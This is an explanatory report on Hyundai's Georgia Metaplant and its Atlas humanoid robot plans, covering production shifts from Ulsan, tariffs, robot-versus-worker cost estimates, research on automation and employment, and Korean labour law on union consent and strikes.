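The Metaplant opened in October 2024 with the electric Ioniq 5 and later added a larger electric car, the Ioniq 9. In spring 2026 it began making the hybrid version of Kia's Sportage, which until then had come from Korea, according to Coastal Courier's *Hyundai Metaplant begins producing third car* (2026). The plant still ran a single shift in June, Van Brimmer reported in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*At the Hyundai Metaplant, manufacturing grows to three models*, 2026). Hyundai planned to add a second shift in the fall and a third by 2028, when the plant would run around the clock.

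The plant's planned capacity keeps growing. *현대차, 美 메타플랜트 최대 80만대 생산 추진⋯현지 생산 비중 80%로* (설, 2026) reports that the group announced the plant in 2022 with a capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year. In September 2025 the target rose to 500,000 by 2028, and in June 2026 the plant's head of manufacturing put it at 580,000. Two months later Muñoz said he was considering 700,000 to 800,000. *Hyundai weighs expanding Georgia factory, which could top Tesla for capacity* (Hansen, 2026) reported that 800,000 would make it the largest car factory in the United States by capacity, but a spokesperson said Hyundai had made no final decision. In January 2026 the plant was still producing fewer than 100,000 vehicles a year.

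Reports of the plant's headcount differ. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Can man and (dog) robot work together?*, put it at more than 1,700 in May 2026. Hansen (2026), in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, put it at more than 3,800 at the end of 2025, citing reports that track Hyundai's job promises to the state. The larger number probably includes workers at other firms on the campus, because the incentive deal behind those promises also covers a battery factory there.

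Hyundai promised 8,100 full-time jobs by 2031 under that deal, which was worth about $2.1 billion to the company. Hansen attributed all of those jobs to the car factory. Van Brimmer's total of 8,500 for the whole campus, including the battery plant and five suppliers, fits better with Hyundai's plan to hire only about 1,000 more assembly workers.

Ulsan built 1.52 million vehicles in 2024 with 31,000 people, or 49 per person. The Metaplant's rate is not clearly higher today, since it builds fewer than 100,000 vehicles with 1,700 people, or at most 59 per person. At 580,000 vehicles, it would build 68 per person across the whole campus, or more than 200 counting only the roughly 2,700 people in the car factory. The higher figure overstates the Metaplant's advantage, because Ulsan's workforce also makes engines and transmissions. Even so, if production of a car moves from Ulsan to Georgia,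 it will probably support fewer jobs there, even before Atlas arrives.

### Machines and people on the line

More than 1,000 robots at the Metaplant stamp, weld, paint, and lift doors and other heavy parts. Hundreds of driverless sleds carry cars and materials between stations, and Spot, the four-legged robot, inspects the welds.

The Metaplant differs most from other car factories in general assembly, where workers fit the interior and other parts to the painted body. Brent Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, told Hansen that most general assembly shops have about 30 robots, while the Metaplant's has more than 300, along with 500 people.

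Some workers supervise machines from tablets. Others do work that requires dexterity, such as positioning seat belts and checking that buttons snap into place. Before they start in the factory, new hires spend a 40-hour week on a training line, where they practise fitting steering wheels, air bags, wiring harnesses and brake lines. Jerald Roach, who heads general assembly, told Van Brimmer that Hyundai had mostly automated the "low-hanging fruit", meaning heavy lifting and repetitive actions.

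Other machines already do much of the heavy and repetitive work at the Metaplant. A large part of what remains is assembly by hand, which the group wants Atlas to begin by 2030. The usual description of Atlas as a machine for heavy and repetitive tasks is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Roach said the robots were no threat to the plant's workers, and Stubbs called a "dark factory", one run entirely by robots, "a sci-fi fantasy in a lot of ways", but neither promised a number of jobs. Stubbs was also speaking about the Metaplant, so his remark does not settle whether the group discussed such a factory elsewhere, as the union said in January.

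### The cars leaving Korea

At least four models that the group built in Korea for American buyers now have an American production line or will get one.

| Model | Built in Korea at | American plant | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioniq 5 | Ulsan, which still makes it | Metaplant | Since October 2024 |
| Kia Sportage hybrid | A Kia plant | Metaplant | Since spring 2026 |
| Tucson hybrid | Ulsan | Hyundai's Alabama plant | Announced in September 2026 |
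| Palisade hybrid, 74,000 a year | Ulsan, which will keep making the model | A US plant | Planned from the second quarter of 2027 |

All four moves come before Atlas is first used in a factory. The Tucson is going to Alabama, where the group has not announced a date for introducing Atlas.

Ulsan had built every Tucson hybrid sold in the United States, according to 최 (2026) in *현대차, 美 앨라배마공장에 6000억 투자…하이브리드·EREV 현지 생산*. Everett (2026) reported in *Hyundai to invest half a billion in Alabama, move Tucson hybrid production* that Muñoz announced the move together with an investment of about $500 million in Alabama. Hyundai sold 158,523 Tucsons of all types in the United States from January to August 2026, according to 송 (2026) in *현대차, 美에 5억달러 투자…투싼 하이브리드도 현지 생산*. If hybrids made up 29 percent of those Tucsons, as they did of all Hyundai's American sales that August, the Tucson hybrid accounts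 for about 70,000 cars a year. Ulsan could lose some 140,000 cars a year between the Tucson hybrid and the Palisade, or 9 percent of its 2024 output.

In January the union complained that the Metaplant was already hurting two Korean factories. One was probably Ulsan's Plant 1, which builds the Ioniq 5, since one of the Metaplant's two assembly lines builds only that car.

There was no general shortage of work, though. Ulsan ran at about full capacity in 2024. According to 최, Muñoz said in October 2026 that the company's most direct problem in Korea that year was that it could not build as many cars as it wanted to sell. He named the strikes as one cause of weak Korean sales. A fall in Korean production in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that Georgia had taken the work.

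The union also opposed a plan to move work within Korea. In June Hyundai proposed cutting transmission output at Ulsan from 360,000 to 200,000 and shifting the difference to Hyundai Transys, a Korean affiliate, according to *Hyundai Motor seeks to cut Ulsan transmission output by 45%* (Jung, 2026). The union bargains only with Hyundai Motor, so it loses work that goes to an affiliate almost as surely as work that goes to Georgia.

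Larger production losses may still be ahead. In 2024, Hyundai built 40 percent of the cars it sold in the United States locally, and it plans to raise that share above 80 percent by 2029, 설 reported. It sold 489,656 cars in the country in the first half of 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Hybrid becomes Hyundai Motor's new US strategy*), a pace of about 980,000 a year. At that pace, the plan would cut annual imports from about 590,000 cars to fewer than 200,000. Sales growth could not make up the difference, because US sales would have to triple to keep imports level. Most of the imports presumably come from Korea, so the union has good reason to expect lower production there unless the Korean plants find buyers elsewhere.

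### Tariffs and the American investment

The United States charges a 15 percent tariff on cars from South Korea. Hyundai Motor's operating profit fell 30.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, although sales rose 3.4 percent to 45.94 trillion won. Lee attributed the fall to the tariffs. The timing supports this, because the tariffs on cars began in April 2025, just after the quarter used for comparison.

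Hyundai can avoid the tariff on cars it sells in America by building them there. "Tariffs are helping accelerate our localization plan," Muñoz told the broadcaster CNBC in August. He added that the plan was older than the tariffs, and the 2022 announcement of the Metaplant supports this. The group's $26 billion American investment, which runs to 2028, includes more capacity for building cars. The group is also raising its target for parts bought in North America from 60 to 80 percent, which threatens work at Korean suppliers.

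A rough calculation suggests that the tariff is a much stronger motive for moving production than robots are. A car imported at a value of $30,000 costs Hyundai $4,500 in tariff. If Ulsan's workers each earn 100 million won a year, the average the union used in January, and account for 49 cars each, wages come to about 2 million won, or $1,500, per car. Even if robots cost nothing and replaced everyone in Ulsan, they would save only a third as much as avoiding the tariff. The estimate leaves out benefits, which would have to be twice as large as wages to close the gap.

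Robots could matter more if the tariff were removed. By making the American plant cheaper to run, they would then give Hyundai less reason to bring the work back to Korea. The size of that effect depends on how fast and reliably Atlas works.

An expert quoted by 설 (2026), in *65세 정년"vs"공장 해외 이전"…고용딜레마 빠진 車 업계*, warned that companies could move production abroad if employment in Korea stayed so rigid. On this view, the guarantees the union wants would speed up the loss it fears. That may be true in the long run, and strikes give any carmaker a reason to spread its production. But the cars leaving Ulsan are ones Hyundai sells in the United States, and Ulsan is due to keep supplying the new Tucson to Korea and other export markets. If Hyundai mainly wanted to get away from Korean labour, it would have reason to move production for those markets too.

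### Why Georgia is an easier place to start

No union contract covers the Metaplant's workers. In Ulsan, by contrast, the company consults union delegates about staffing before it puts a new model on a line. The two sides discuss how much labour the new car will need, measured in "man-hours", and how many people will therefore work at each stage.

Disputes over these talks can stop production. On the morning of 2 November 2026, managers sent test versions of a hybrid Genesis G80, a luxury saloon, down a line at Ulsan's Plant 5. According to 최, the company said the delegates had refused to discuss staffing, while the union side objected that the talks were not finished. Workers also feared that the new model would mean fewer jobs. Union representatives blocked the cars, according to Moon (2026) in *Hyundai's Genesis production halted amid dispute over new models*, and the line stopped. About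 an hour after the tests began, Hyundai stopped paying everyone in the department. The line restarted at 5 p.m. the next day, after the company shelved the test cars for the time being and agreed to talks on staffing, according to 김재성 (2026) in *현대차 울산공장 제네시스 생산라인, 이틀 만에 재가동*.

That dispute was about a new version of a car the plant already built. A robot that took over whole jobs would raise the same question more sharply, and again at every station. In Georgia, managers can try a robot at one station, move it to another and change the work around it without negotiating each step with a union.

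The Metaplant is also still hiring, so a robot can at first fill a job that nobody holds yet, whereas in Ulsan robots would be introduced into jobs that people already do. Very few of the Metaplant's workers have previous experience in the car industry, according to Roach, and a state-funded programme trains them from the start to work among robots.

Hyundai's incentive deal in Georgia commits it to 8,100 jobs by 2031, a constraint it does not face in Ulsan. If Atlas held down hiring too much, Hyundai could miss that target. There are also practical reasons to start using Atlas in Georgia: the plant is new, Atlas trains on the same site, and the group plans to build the robots in the United States.

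### Automation coming back to Ulsan

Atlas has no deployment date in Korea, so nobody can yet test the union's prediction that robots will return from Georgia. Other forms of automation have already reached Ulsan. Hyundai has completed a 2.6 trillion won electric-car plant there, its first new Korean factory in 30 years, according to *Hyundai Motor completes $1.9 bil. EV plant in Ulsan* (Nam, 2026). As at the Metaplant, driverless vehicles carry parts and car bodies. Twelve collaborative robots, which are designed to work close to people, help install drive systems and heavy batteries.

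The new Ulsan plant partly fits the union's forecast that Hyundai would build highly automated factories in Korea. It fits the forecast of idle Korean sites less well, because it can build 200,000 cars a year and brings Hyundai's Korean capacity above 2 million. Hyundai also did not simply copy its Georgia plant, since construction in Ulsan began in late 2023, before the Metaplant opened, and the company plans to share what it learns there with its plants abroad.

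### What the union asked for and what Hyundai agreed to

The union asked Hyundai to keep production in Korea to keep the plants busy and jobs secure. The two sides had been negotiating the rebuilding of old Ulsan lines since June, and on 23 October 2026 they signed an agreement that also settled which plants would build which cars. Hyundai had wanted to move production of 200,000 Palisade hybrids to the United States but settled for 74,000, a cut of 63 percent, according to *현대차, 울산공장 재건축 최종 합의…美 생산 이관 물량 7.4만대 확정* (정, 2026). *Hyundai Motor scales back US production shift after union talks* (Byun, 2026) also described the reduction as a way to secure Korean jobs.

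The company had already lowered its figure to 74,000 by 12 October, according to Edaily's *현대차 팰리세이드 美 생산 계획…국내 물량·고용대책 놓고 노사 협의* (2026). If 200,000 was an opening bid, the union won less than the size of the cut suggests.

The union also got other commitments. Hyundai will build an extended-range version of the Genesis GV70, an electric car with an engine that recharges its battery, in Ulsan from March 2027. It had considered building that car in the United States. Ulsan's Plant 4 will remain the main factory for the Palisade and have priority for building its successors. The Asan plant will take over some production of the Avante, a compact saloon, for North America, but the work will return to Ulsan if Ulsan's production volume falls below an agreed level.

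Edaily (2026) reported in *‘효율·고용’ 절충…현대차·기아 공장 재편안 나왔다* that Hyundai and Kia had also promised new hiring in their union agreements, which it warned could raise the companies' fixed costs. The union had won a say over which cars leave Korea and how many, even though the tariff still gave Hyundai a strong reason to move them. None of the reported terms concerned robots.

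## Would the robots cost jobs?

If Atlas works as well as the group hopes, Hyundai will probably need fewer people to build each car. That doesn't necessarily mean layoffs, because a company can also shrink its workforce by hiring fewer people.

The union supported its prediction of an "employment shock" by comparing the wages of three workers with the upkeep of one robot. At 100 million won each, the workers cost 300 million won a year, while Hyundai buys the robot only once. The Asia Business Daily, citing the financial sector, put the price of Atlas at about $130,000, or 200 million won. At that price, buying a robot costs as much as three workers earn in eight months. The Korea Times put upkeep at up to 14 million won a year but named no source.

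The union's comparison assumes that one robot does the work of three people. To do that, the robot would have to work around the clock, at human speed, with nobody watching it. Hyundai's Korean lines run two shifts, so a robot working at human speed in Ulsan could replace two workers at most. The three-worker assumption fits the Metaplant better, because that plant is due to run around the clock by 2028.

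### What an hour of robot work costs

A fairer comparison spreads the price over the robot's working life, adds the running costs, and divides the total by the work the robot gets done:

**Robot cost per hour = (price ÷ years of service + yearly maintenance, energy and supervision) ÷ (hours worked per year × speed relative to a worker)**

The speed is 1 if the robot works as fast as a person and 0.5 if it takes twice as long. The result is the cost of having the robot do the work a person does in an hour, so it is directly comparable to a worker's hourly cost.

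Only three of the figures needed for an example come from press reports. The rest are assumptions.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one robot | 200 million won | Financial-sector estimate in The Asia Business Daily |
| Years of service | 5 | Assumption |
| Maintenance | 14 million won a year | Upper estimate in The Korea Times |
| Energy | 1 million won a year | Assumption |
| Supervision | 20 million won a year | Assumption: one person per shift for every ten robots, on a worker's pay |
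| Robot's scheduled hours | 3,840 a year | Assumption: two eight-hour shifts on 240 days |
| Worker's pay | 100 million won a year | The union's figure |
| Worker's hours | 1,920 a year | Assumption: one eight-hour shift on 240 days |

If its purchase price is spread over five years, the robot costs 75 million won a year, including 40 million for the purchase. A worker costs about 52,000 won an hour. The robot's hourly cost depends on its speed and on how much of the scheduled time it works.

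| Speed relative to a worker | Share of scheduled time worked | Cost of one worker-hour of output |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 90% | 22,000 won |
| Same | 50% | 39,000 won |
| Half | 90% | 43,000 won |
| Half | 50% | 78,000 won |

A robot that is either slow or often idle can still be cheaper than a worker, but one that is both is much more expensive. The robot costs 75 million won, which is 37.5 percent of two workers' combined pay, so it breaks even when it does 37.5 percent of the work they would do in the same two shifts.

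The amount of supervision could change this result more than the price could. If one person had to watch every two robots instead of every ten, each robot's yearly cost would rise to 155 million won, and it would have to produce 78 percent of two workers' output to break even. Doubling the price to 400 million won would raise the break-even point only to 58 percent. How much supervision Atlas needs will depend largely on its error rate, which is unpublished.

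Boston Dynamics estimates that most customers' investments will pay off within two years, which gives a rough idea of the performance it expects. At the pay and running costs assumed here, a robot would have to do about two thirds of the combined work of two workers to earn back its price in that time. If it worked at half speed and ran 90 percent of the time, it would take more than three and a half years.

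The example probably understates the cost of a Korean worker, since the 100 million won salary leaves out severance pay and the employer's insurance contributions. It may also understate the cost of the robot, since it leaves out training the robot and fitting it into the plant. The five-year service life is a guess, because no factory has yet used the robot in regular production. If the robot lasted only two years, the break-even point would rise to 68 percent.

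Even a cheap robot does not necessarily eliminate a job. A worker who puts parts in order may also deal with damaged packaging, missing deliveries and wrong labels. If Atlas can only put the parts in order, Hyundai saves a salary only by combining the leftover tasks of several workers into fewer jobs.

### Hyundai's answer to the fear about jobs

Some in the industry support Hyundai's argument that robots will mainly do work people avoid. Alex Shikany of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told Hansen that factories are automating "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs, but that people no longer want those jobs.

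Robots that lift heavy parts could prevent injuries and might help older workers stay in their jobs longer. But Hyundai probably doesn't have trouble finding workers for its Korean plants, because it pays well.

The company also expects robots to create new kinds of work. Some of it is easy to foresee, because the robots will need people to supervise, train and repair them, but it is harder to predict how many people that will take.

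The group, which employs about 250,000 people, plans to put more than 25,000 robots into its plants. Under the assumptions in the example, they would do the work of 45,000 people at full speed, or 22,500 at half speed. The figures give a sense of the plan's scale but are not forecasts, because the group will install the robots over several years and in several countries, and not every plant runs two shifts.

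Supervising 25,000 robots would take 5,000 people if each of two shifts had one supervisor for every ten robots. Maintenance would add at most 3,500 jobs, even if the whole upkeep budget of 350 billion won went on wages, at 100 million won per worker. Training would probably add few jobs, because Boston Dynamics can copy a skill from one robot to all the others.

Building the robots also creates jobs, but the robots' cost limits how many. The whole fleet would cost about 1.9 trillion won a year, including the purchase price. If all of that went to wages, it would support fewer than 19,000 jobs paying 100 million won a year. A robot saves money only if it costs less than the labour it replaces, so spending on robots cannot pay for as many equally well-paid jobs as it removes. The number of new jobs would come closest to the number lost if the robots were slow and needed a lot of attention,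 but then Hyundai would have little reason to buy them.

Employment can hold up, then, only if extra money comes from somewhere else. Hyundai could sell more cars, but cheaper labour would do little to raise sales. Wages in Ulsan are roughly $1,500 per car, or 5 percent of the value of a $30,000 car. If robots halved the labour in each car and Hyundai passed all the savings on to buyers, the price would fall by 2.5 percent, but sales would have to double to keep everyone employed.

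Selling robots to other companies is more promising. If Atlas succeeds outside the car industry, the people who build and service it could eventually outnumber the workers it replaces at Hyundai. Some of the customers might then employ fewer people, but those job losses would be outside Hyundai.

Many of the new jobs would also be far from the union's members. Atlas trains in Georgia, and the group plans to build both the robots and their actuators in the United States. The robots have to be supervised and repaired where they work, so these are the jobs Ulsan workers could most plausibly get. But Hyundai might give the repairs to an affiliate or a subcontractor, whose employees the union does not represent.

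Experienced assemblers could help train Atlas, which learns partly from people who guide it through a task, because they know how a part should feel when it goes in properly. But workers who teach a robot an assembly job may be helping to eliminate that job, so it would be reasonable for them to ask for a guarantee before they agree.

### What earlier robots did to employment

Economists have studied this question for conventional industrial robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies. The best-known American study, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), compared commuting zones (areas where most people both live and work) from 1990 to 2007.

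Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether employment and wages had done worse in areas more exposed to robots. They calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and how far robots had spread in each industry. An area with many car workers was highly exposed because the car industry used a lot of robots, whatever the local factories decided to buy. Simply comparing places with many and few robots would be misleading, because a declining factory town might lose jobs for other reasons.

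In the past, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a place where 60 percent of people work, a thousand workers correspond to a population of about 1,670, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points means about 3.3 fewer people in work. This matches the national average of about 3.3 workers replaced per robot in Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*.

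In a 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave a higher estimate, that each new robot reduces employment in the local area by 5.6 workers. The national loss is smaller, partly because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods.

The two economists also checked whether the exposed areas had been falling behind before 1990, and found no sign of it. This makes it more likely that robots caused the losses. But a study of this kind can't rule out every other change that hit the same industries at the same time.

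German research found a less worrying pattern, in which robots reduced manufacturing employment in the affected areas but new service jobs fully made up for the loss. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) reached this result using a similar measure of exposure and detailed administrative data. An earlier version, *German Robots*, put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot.

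Findings on individual workers are more relevant to the dispute in Ulsan. In *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), Dauth and colleagues found that robots did not raise existing manufacturing workers' risk of losing their jobs between 1994 and 2014. Many changed occupation but stayed with the same employer. The 2021 version found that these workers' employment within their firms became more stable because they took over new tasks in their original plants. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the burden.

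The German evidence supports part of Hyundai's argument, since companies there found other work for their existing employees. It also supports the union's fear that there will be fewer jobs, because the manufacturing jobs still disappeared. The new jobs were in services, so they would not have brought a metalworkers' union new members to replace those it lost.

Hyundai's Korean workforce probably resembles Germany's more than America's, because it has a strong union that already negotiates with the company about staffing. Workers at suppliers and subcontractors have less protection, so the American results may apply better to them.

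Both studies predate humanoid robots, so their estimates may be too high or too low for Atlas. A welding arm is fast and rarely stops, so one arm may replace more people than one Atlas would. But the Germans who kept their jobs did so by moving to work that robots could not do, and humanoids are meant to do many kinds of work. If Atlas becomes good at assembly, workers will have fewer tasks in the plant to move to.

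### Korea's many robots

Korea has more industrial robots per manufacturing employee than any other country. In 2025 it had 1,066 for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every nine, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), which uses statistics from the International Federation of Robotics. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the following comparison, based on the same statistics.

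| Country | Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| China | 193 |
| World average | 152 |

Earlier in 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave Korea a higher figure, 1,220 for 2024. Korean factories almost certainly did not get rid of an eighth of their robots in a year, because the federation had reported average growth of 7 percent a year since 2019. The difference more likely comes from a change in the data, perhaps in the employment figures, so the two numbers are not good evidence of a trend.

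Korea's lead in robot density does not prove that factories can add robots without losing jobs, even though the country still has a large car industry. Robot density does not measure how many people Korean factories would have employed without the robots. It also rises when a factory cuts staff and buys no robots.

The figure is more useful for showing what remains to be automated. Korean factories have presumably already automated much of the work that suits a fixed robot arm, such as welding and painting. As at the Metaplant, people mostly do the work that fixed machines cannot, and humanoids are meant to do that work.

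New factories also start with more robots per person than old ones. The Metaplant opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or roughly one robot for every two people, compared with about one for every seven in a traditional car factory, according to *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论.

### Fewer hires and a weaker union

In Ulsan, the German pattern would mean that current workers mostly keep their jobs while Hyundai hires fewer young people. The company could do this without dismissing anyone, since many of its workers are close to retirement. Robots could also cut workers' overtime, and with it their pay, before they removed any jobs. In Korea, where Atlas has no start date, a slow decline in jobs is therefore more likely in the near future than an "employment shock". Both sides could more easily overlook a slow decline, because the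 people who lost out would never have worked at Hyundai.

During the 2026 pay talks, The Asia Business Daily's column *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike* urged the union to think less about the next pay rise and more about jobs for future generations, and to propose its own compromise on robots. It also urged management to prepare measures for displaced workers. It predicted that by 2036 the union would no longer be able to stop production with a strike, because every stoppage would give management another reason to bring in robots.

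The column gave no evidence for that date, and the prediction underestimates how much an assembly line depends on every station. If robots did 80 percent of the work and union members did the rest, a strike could still stop the line. The people who supervise and repair the robots could strike too, if they belonged to the union. The union would lose the power to stop production only when Hyundai could run whole processes without union members, or build the same cars elsewhere, as it already does with some models.

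## What Korean law and the existing contract say about union consent

No Korean statute gives a union a general right to refuse new machinery. The union could still delay a robot's introduction in Ulsan, bargain over its effects on jobs and, in many circumstances, strike lawfully over those effects. Whether it could also veto the robot depends on its contract with Hyundai.

The union could have a right to information about the plan, to consultation, or to prior consent. Only a right to prior consent would let it keep a robot out.

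### What the statutes give employees

The Act on the Promotion of Employees' Participation and Cooperation requires workplaces with 30 or more employees to have a labour-management council, with equal numbers from each side. This Act and several other laws give employees different powers over different parts of a robot project.

| Subject | Law | Employees' power |
|---|---|---|
| Production and staffing plans | Participation Act | Information |
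| New machinery, new technology and changes to work processes | Participation Act | Consultation |
| Dismissals for business reasons | Labor Standards Act | Consultation, with 50 days' notice |
| Safety measures for newly introduced dangerous machinery | Occupational Safety and Health Act | Joint decision |
| Changes to work rules that leave employees worse off | Labor Standards Act | Consent |

The company must consult the council about the robot itself, but the council cannot block it. The safety committee has more power, because its two sides must jointly decide on protective measures when a company brings in dangerous machinery. A 90-kilogram robot that walks among people without a fence would probably count as dangerous machinery. But if the committee cannot agree, the matter goes to arbitration. Employees could use this procedure to get speed limits or separate walkways, and perhaps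 to delay the robot, but not to refuse it indefinitely.

The rule in the last row gives employees a real right of consent. Hyundai needs the agreement of a union representing most employees, or of most employees, before it makes its work rules less favourable to them. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this strictly in a case about Hyundai's managers, ruling that a company could not skip consent just because a change seemed reasonable. The requirement would apply if Hyundai made its rules on pay or hours less favourable to suit the robots, but not if it put a robot on the line without changing the rules.

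### What the contract may add

A collective agreement can go further than these laws, and Hyundai's has a clause on new technology. But in the passages of the January letter that The Asia Business Daily published, the union cited no clause to support its condition. The two sides' public statements do not make clear whether the clause gives the union a veto or only a right to talks.

One word in a contract can determine whether management needs the union's consent. Korean contracts distinguish *hyeobui* (consultation) from *hapui* (agreement), and a joint committee may either "deliberate" on a matter or "deliberate and decide" it. If the committee only deliberates, management can hear the objections and still install the robot. If an evenly split committee has to decide, a tie produces no decision, and the company breaches the contract if it installs the robot anyway. The union could then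 ask a court for an injunction.

Even the word "agreement" might not be enough in court. Korean judges have sometimes read a promise to agree with the union on restructuring as a promise to consult it seriously, because they did not believe management had meant to give up its power to run the business. In other cases they have enforced consent clauses and declared dismissals void, unless the union had abused its right to refuse. A union that rejected every robot on any terms would risk being found to have abused that right. Asking for job guarantees and explaining why the company's offer was inadequate would put it in a stronger position.

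### How Hyundai has introduced changes before

In practice, Hyundai has often sought the union's agreement before changing how people work. The closest precedent for Atlas is probably the 2020 "One-Kit" production method, which simplified assembly work. The name suggests that workers receive a car's parts as a kit, and preparing those kits would resemble the parts sequencing planned for Atlas.

Woo and Kim reported in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that the union's consent made the change possible, even though the new method was expected to require fewer workers. The union put agreement on attrition and reassignment ahead of pay increases, so it was willing to accept such a method if its current members kept their jobs.

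The two sides also had a joint Employment Stability Committee, which entered its second phase in 2020 with seven outside advisers. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* reported that labour and management presented retraining as a main response to future job losses. The committee seems to have served more to plan for such changes than to approve individual machines.

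Agreements on where people will work can be specific. In the deal to rebuild Ulsan's Plant 1 and Line 42, Hyundai promised displaced workers priority for jobs at the new electric-car plant and a right to return after the reconstruction. The two sides postponed a decision on compensation for the 40-month shutdown. They reached the deal two days after the union secured the right to strike, according to Herald Economy's *Agreement reached Friday, two days after union secured strike rights on Wednesday*. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of a strike helped.

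In the November 2026 dispute over the Genesis G80 test cars, the union had something close to a temporary veto because it could stop the line. This does not show that the contract entitled the union to refuse the cars.

More recent promises about technology are also weaker than a veto. In July 2026 the two sides were close to a special accord on consultation about AI, electric-car plants, batteries and hydrogen fuel cells, according to Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). 권 and 황 (2026) reported in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* that the August settlement provided for a "joint response" to new technology. Neither "consultation" nor "joint response" means that Hyundai needs the union's consent. The union would also have had less reason to seek consultation if it already had a clear veto over AI, though the accord covered many business decisions besides robots.

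### The Yellow Envelope Act

The union's legal position on strikes improved on 10 March 2026, when the Yellow Envelope Act took effect. The National Assembly had passed this amendment to the trade-union law in August 2025. It is named after a 2014 campaign in which people sent donations in yellow envelopes to help SsangYong Motor workers, whom a court had ordered to pay 4.7 billion won in damages over a strike.

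The amendment changed who counts as an employer. If a company has real and specific control over the working conditions of people it did not hire, such as a subcontractor's employees, it may now have to bargain with them about the matters it controls.

It also widened the definition of a labour dispute. The old definition covered disagreements about setting working conditions such as pay, hours and dismissals. The new one adds disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions and over an employer's clear breach of a collective agreement, but only on certain subjects, including pay, hours, dismissal and safety, in the case of a breach. Those subjects do not automatically include new technology, so the union would probably have to rely on the part about management decisions.

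Finally, the amendment limits damages claims. The law already protected unions and workers from such claims over lawful strikes. When a strike is unlawful, a court must now set each worker's share according to factors such as the worker's role in the union and in the strike, instead of holding everyone liable for the full loss. Workers can ask the court to reduce the amount, and an employer can waive its claim. This lower personal risk makes it easier for workers to join a strike whose legality is uncertain, as a strike over robots might be.

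### Could the union lawfully strike over a robot?

Before the amendment, the Supreme Court treated decisions such as restructuring or closing part of a business as matters for management. A strike mainly meant to stop such a decision was generally unlawful, even if the decision was bound to worsen working conditions. Under that approach, Hyundai could have argued that buying robots was an investment decision and that the union could bargain only over its consequences.

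The new definition weakens this argument but does not remove it. In its guidelines, the labour ministry distinguishes a business decision from its effects on employees. A merger, a sale or an overseas investment is not in itself subject to bargaining. But if dismissals or job transfers are objectively foreseeable, the union can demand protection against them.

By that reasoning, a strike over Atlas in Georgia would be hard to defend, because the effect on Ulsan is indirect and may be years away. The union would also have a weak case against a trial of a few robots in Ulsan that affected no one's job. Its case would be much stronger if Hyundai planned to replace workers at particular stations, move them elsewhere or cut their overtime, because it would then be hard to deny that the decision affected working conditions.

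The wording of the union's demand also matters. Lee reported that in June 2026 the union was ready to strike for job protections against Atlas. A demand for job protection falls more clearly within lawful bargaining than a demand that Hyundai never buy a robot. But the union can strike for terms that the law would not give it, including a right of consent.

The existing contract may restrict when the union can strike. While a collective agreement is in force, Korean unions generally have a duty not to strike to change terms it already settles. If the contract settles how the two sides handle new technology, a strike to turn consultation into a veto would be legally safer during the 2027 contract talks. The duty would not necessarily prevent a strike over a subject the contract does not cover, such as guaranteed staffing levels for humanoid robots.

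Physically blocking a machine outside a lawful strike, as union representatives did with the Genesis test cars, is legally riskier than striking. But a strike only puts pressure on the company. If the workers returned without an agreement, Hyundai could still install the robot unless the contract prevented it.

Employers object that almost any important business decision affects working conditions, so the new wording could expose investments and plant relocations to strikes. The criticism is fair, because the amendment does not say how direct the effect must be. The ministry's distinction helps, but its guidelines do not bind the courts, which will have to set the limit. The employers' objection is weaker when a robot takes over a particular worker's job, because deciding to use the robot is then almost the same as deciding to replace that worker.

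### The subcontractors' case

The first big dispute at Hyundai under the amended law was about subcontractors' employees, not robots. The Korean Metal Workers' Union demanded talks with Hyundai on their behalf. An employer that receives such a demand must post a notice of it so that other unions can join. The union asked the Ulsan Regional Labor Relations Commission, a state body, to order Hyundai to post the notice. The commission first had to decide whether Hyundai was an employer of these workers.

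The commission held its first hearing on 20 May 2026, according to Herald Economy's *Ulsan labor panel fails to reach verdict after May 20 first hearing*. It reached no decision at its second hearing on 1 June, but accepted the petition on 15 June. The Investor's *First major test of 'Yellow Envelope' law broadens employer responsibility* reported that the commission ruled in favour of ten subcontractor unions and recognised Hyundai as an employer for bargaining purposes.

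Business groups had feared such rulings. *Recognizing Even Company Cafeterias as Bargaining Targets Will Deepen Confusion*, a Financial News editorial published the next day, argued that their fears had come true. It listed production workers, canteen staff and sales employees among those Hyundai would have to bargain with. But a month later, Edaily's *현대차, 구내식당 직교섭 하라"던 노동당국…"대리점 영업사원은 교섭의무 X* (2026) reported that, under the ruling, Hyundai had no duty to bargain with sales staff at dealerships. The federation accused the commission of taking Hyundai's side and ignoring the purpose of the new law.

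The case then went to the National Labor Relations Commission, which also found that Hyundai had to bargain. Reports differ on how far that duty goes. On 6 November, Herald Economy reported in a headline that the commission had set no limit on bargaining topics. Four days later, 최 said the ruling recognised Hyundai as an employer on workplace safety for canteen, security, facilities and cleaning staff. Both could be right if the commission based its finding on Hyundai's control over safety but let the unions raise any topic in the talks.

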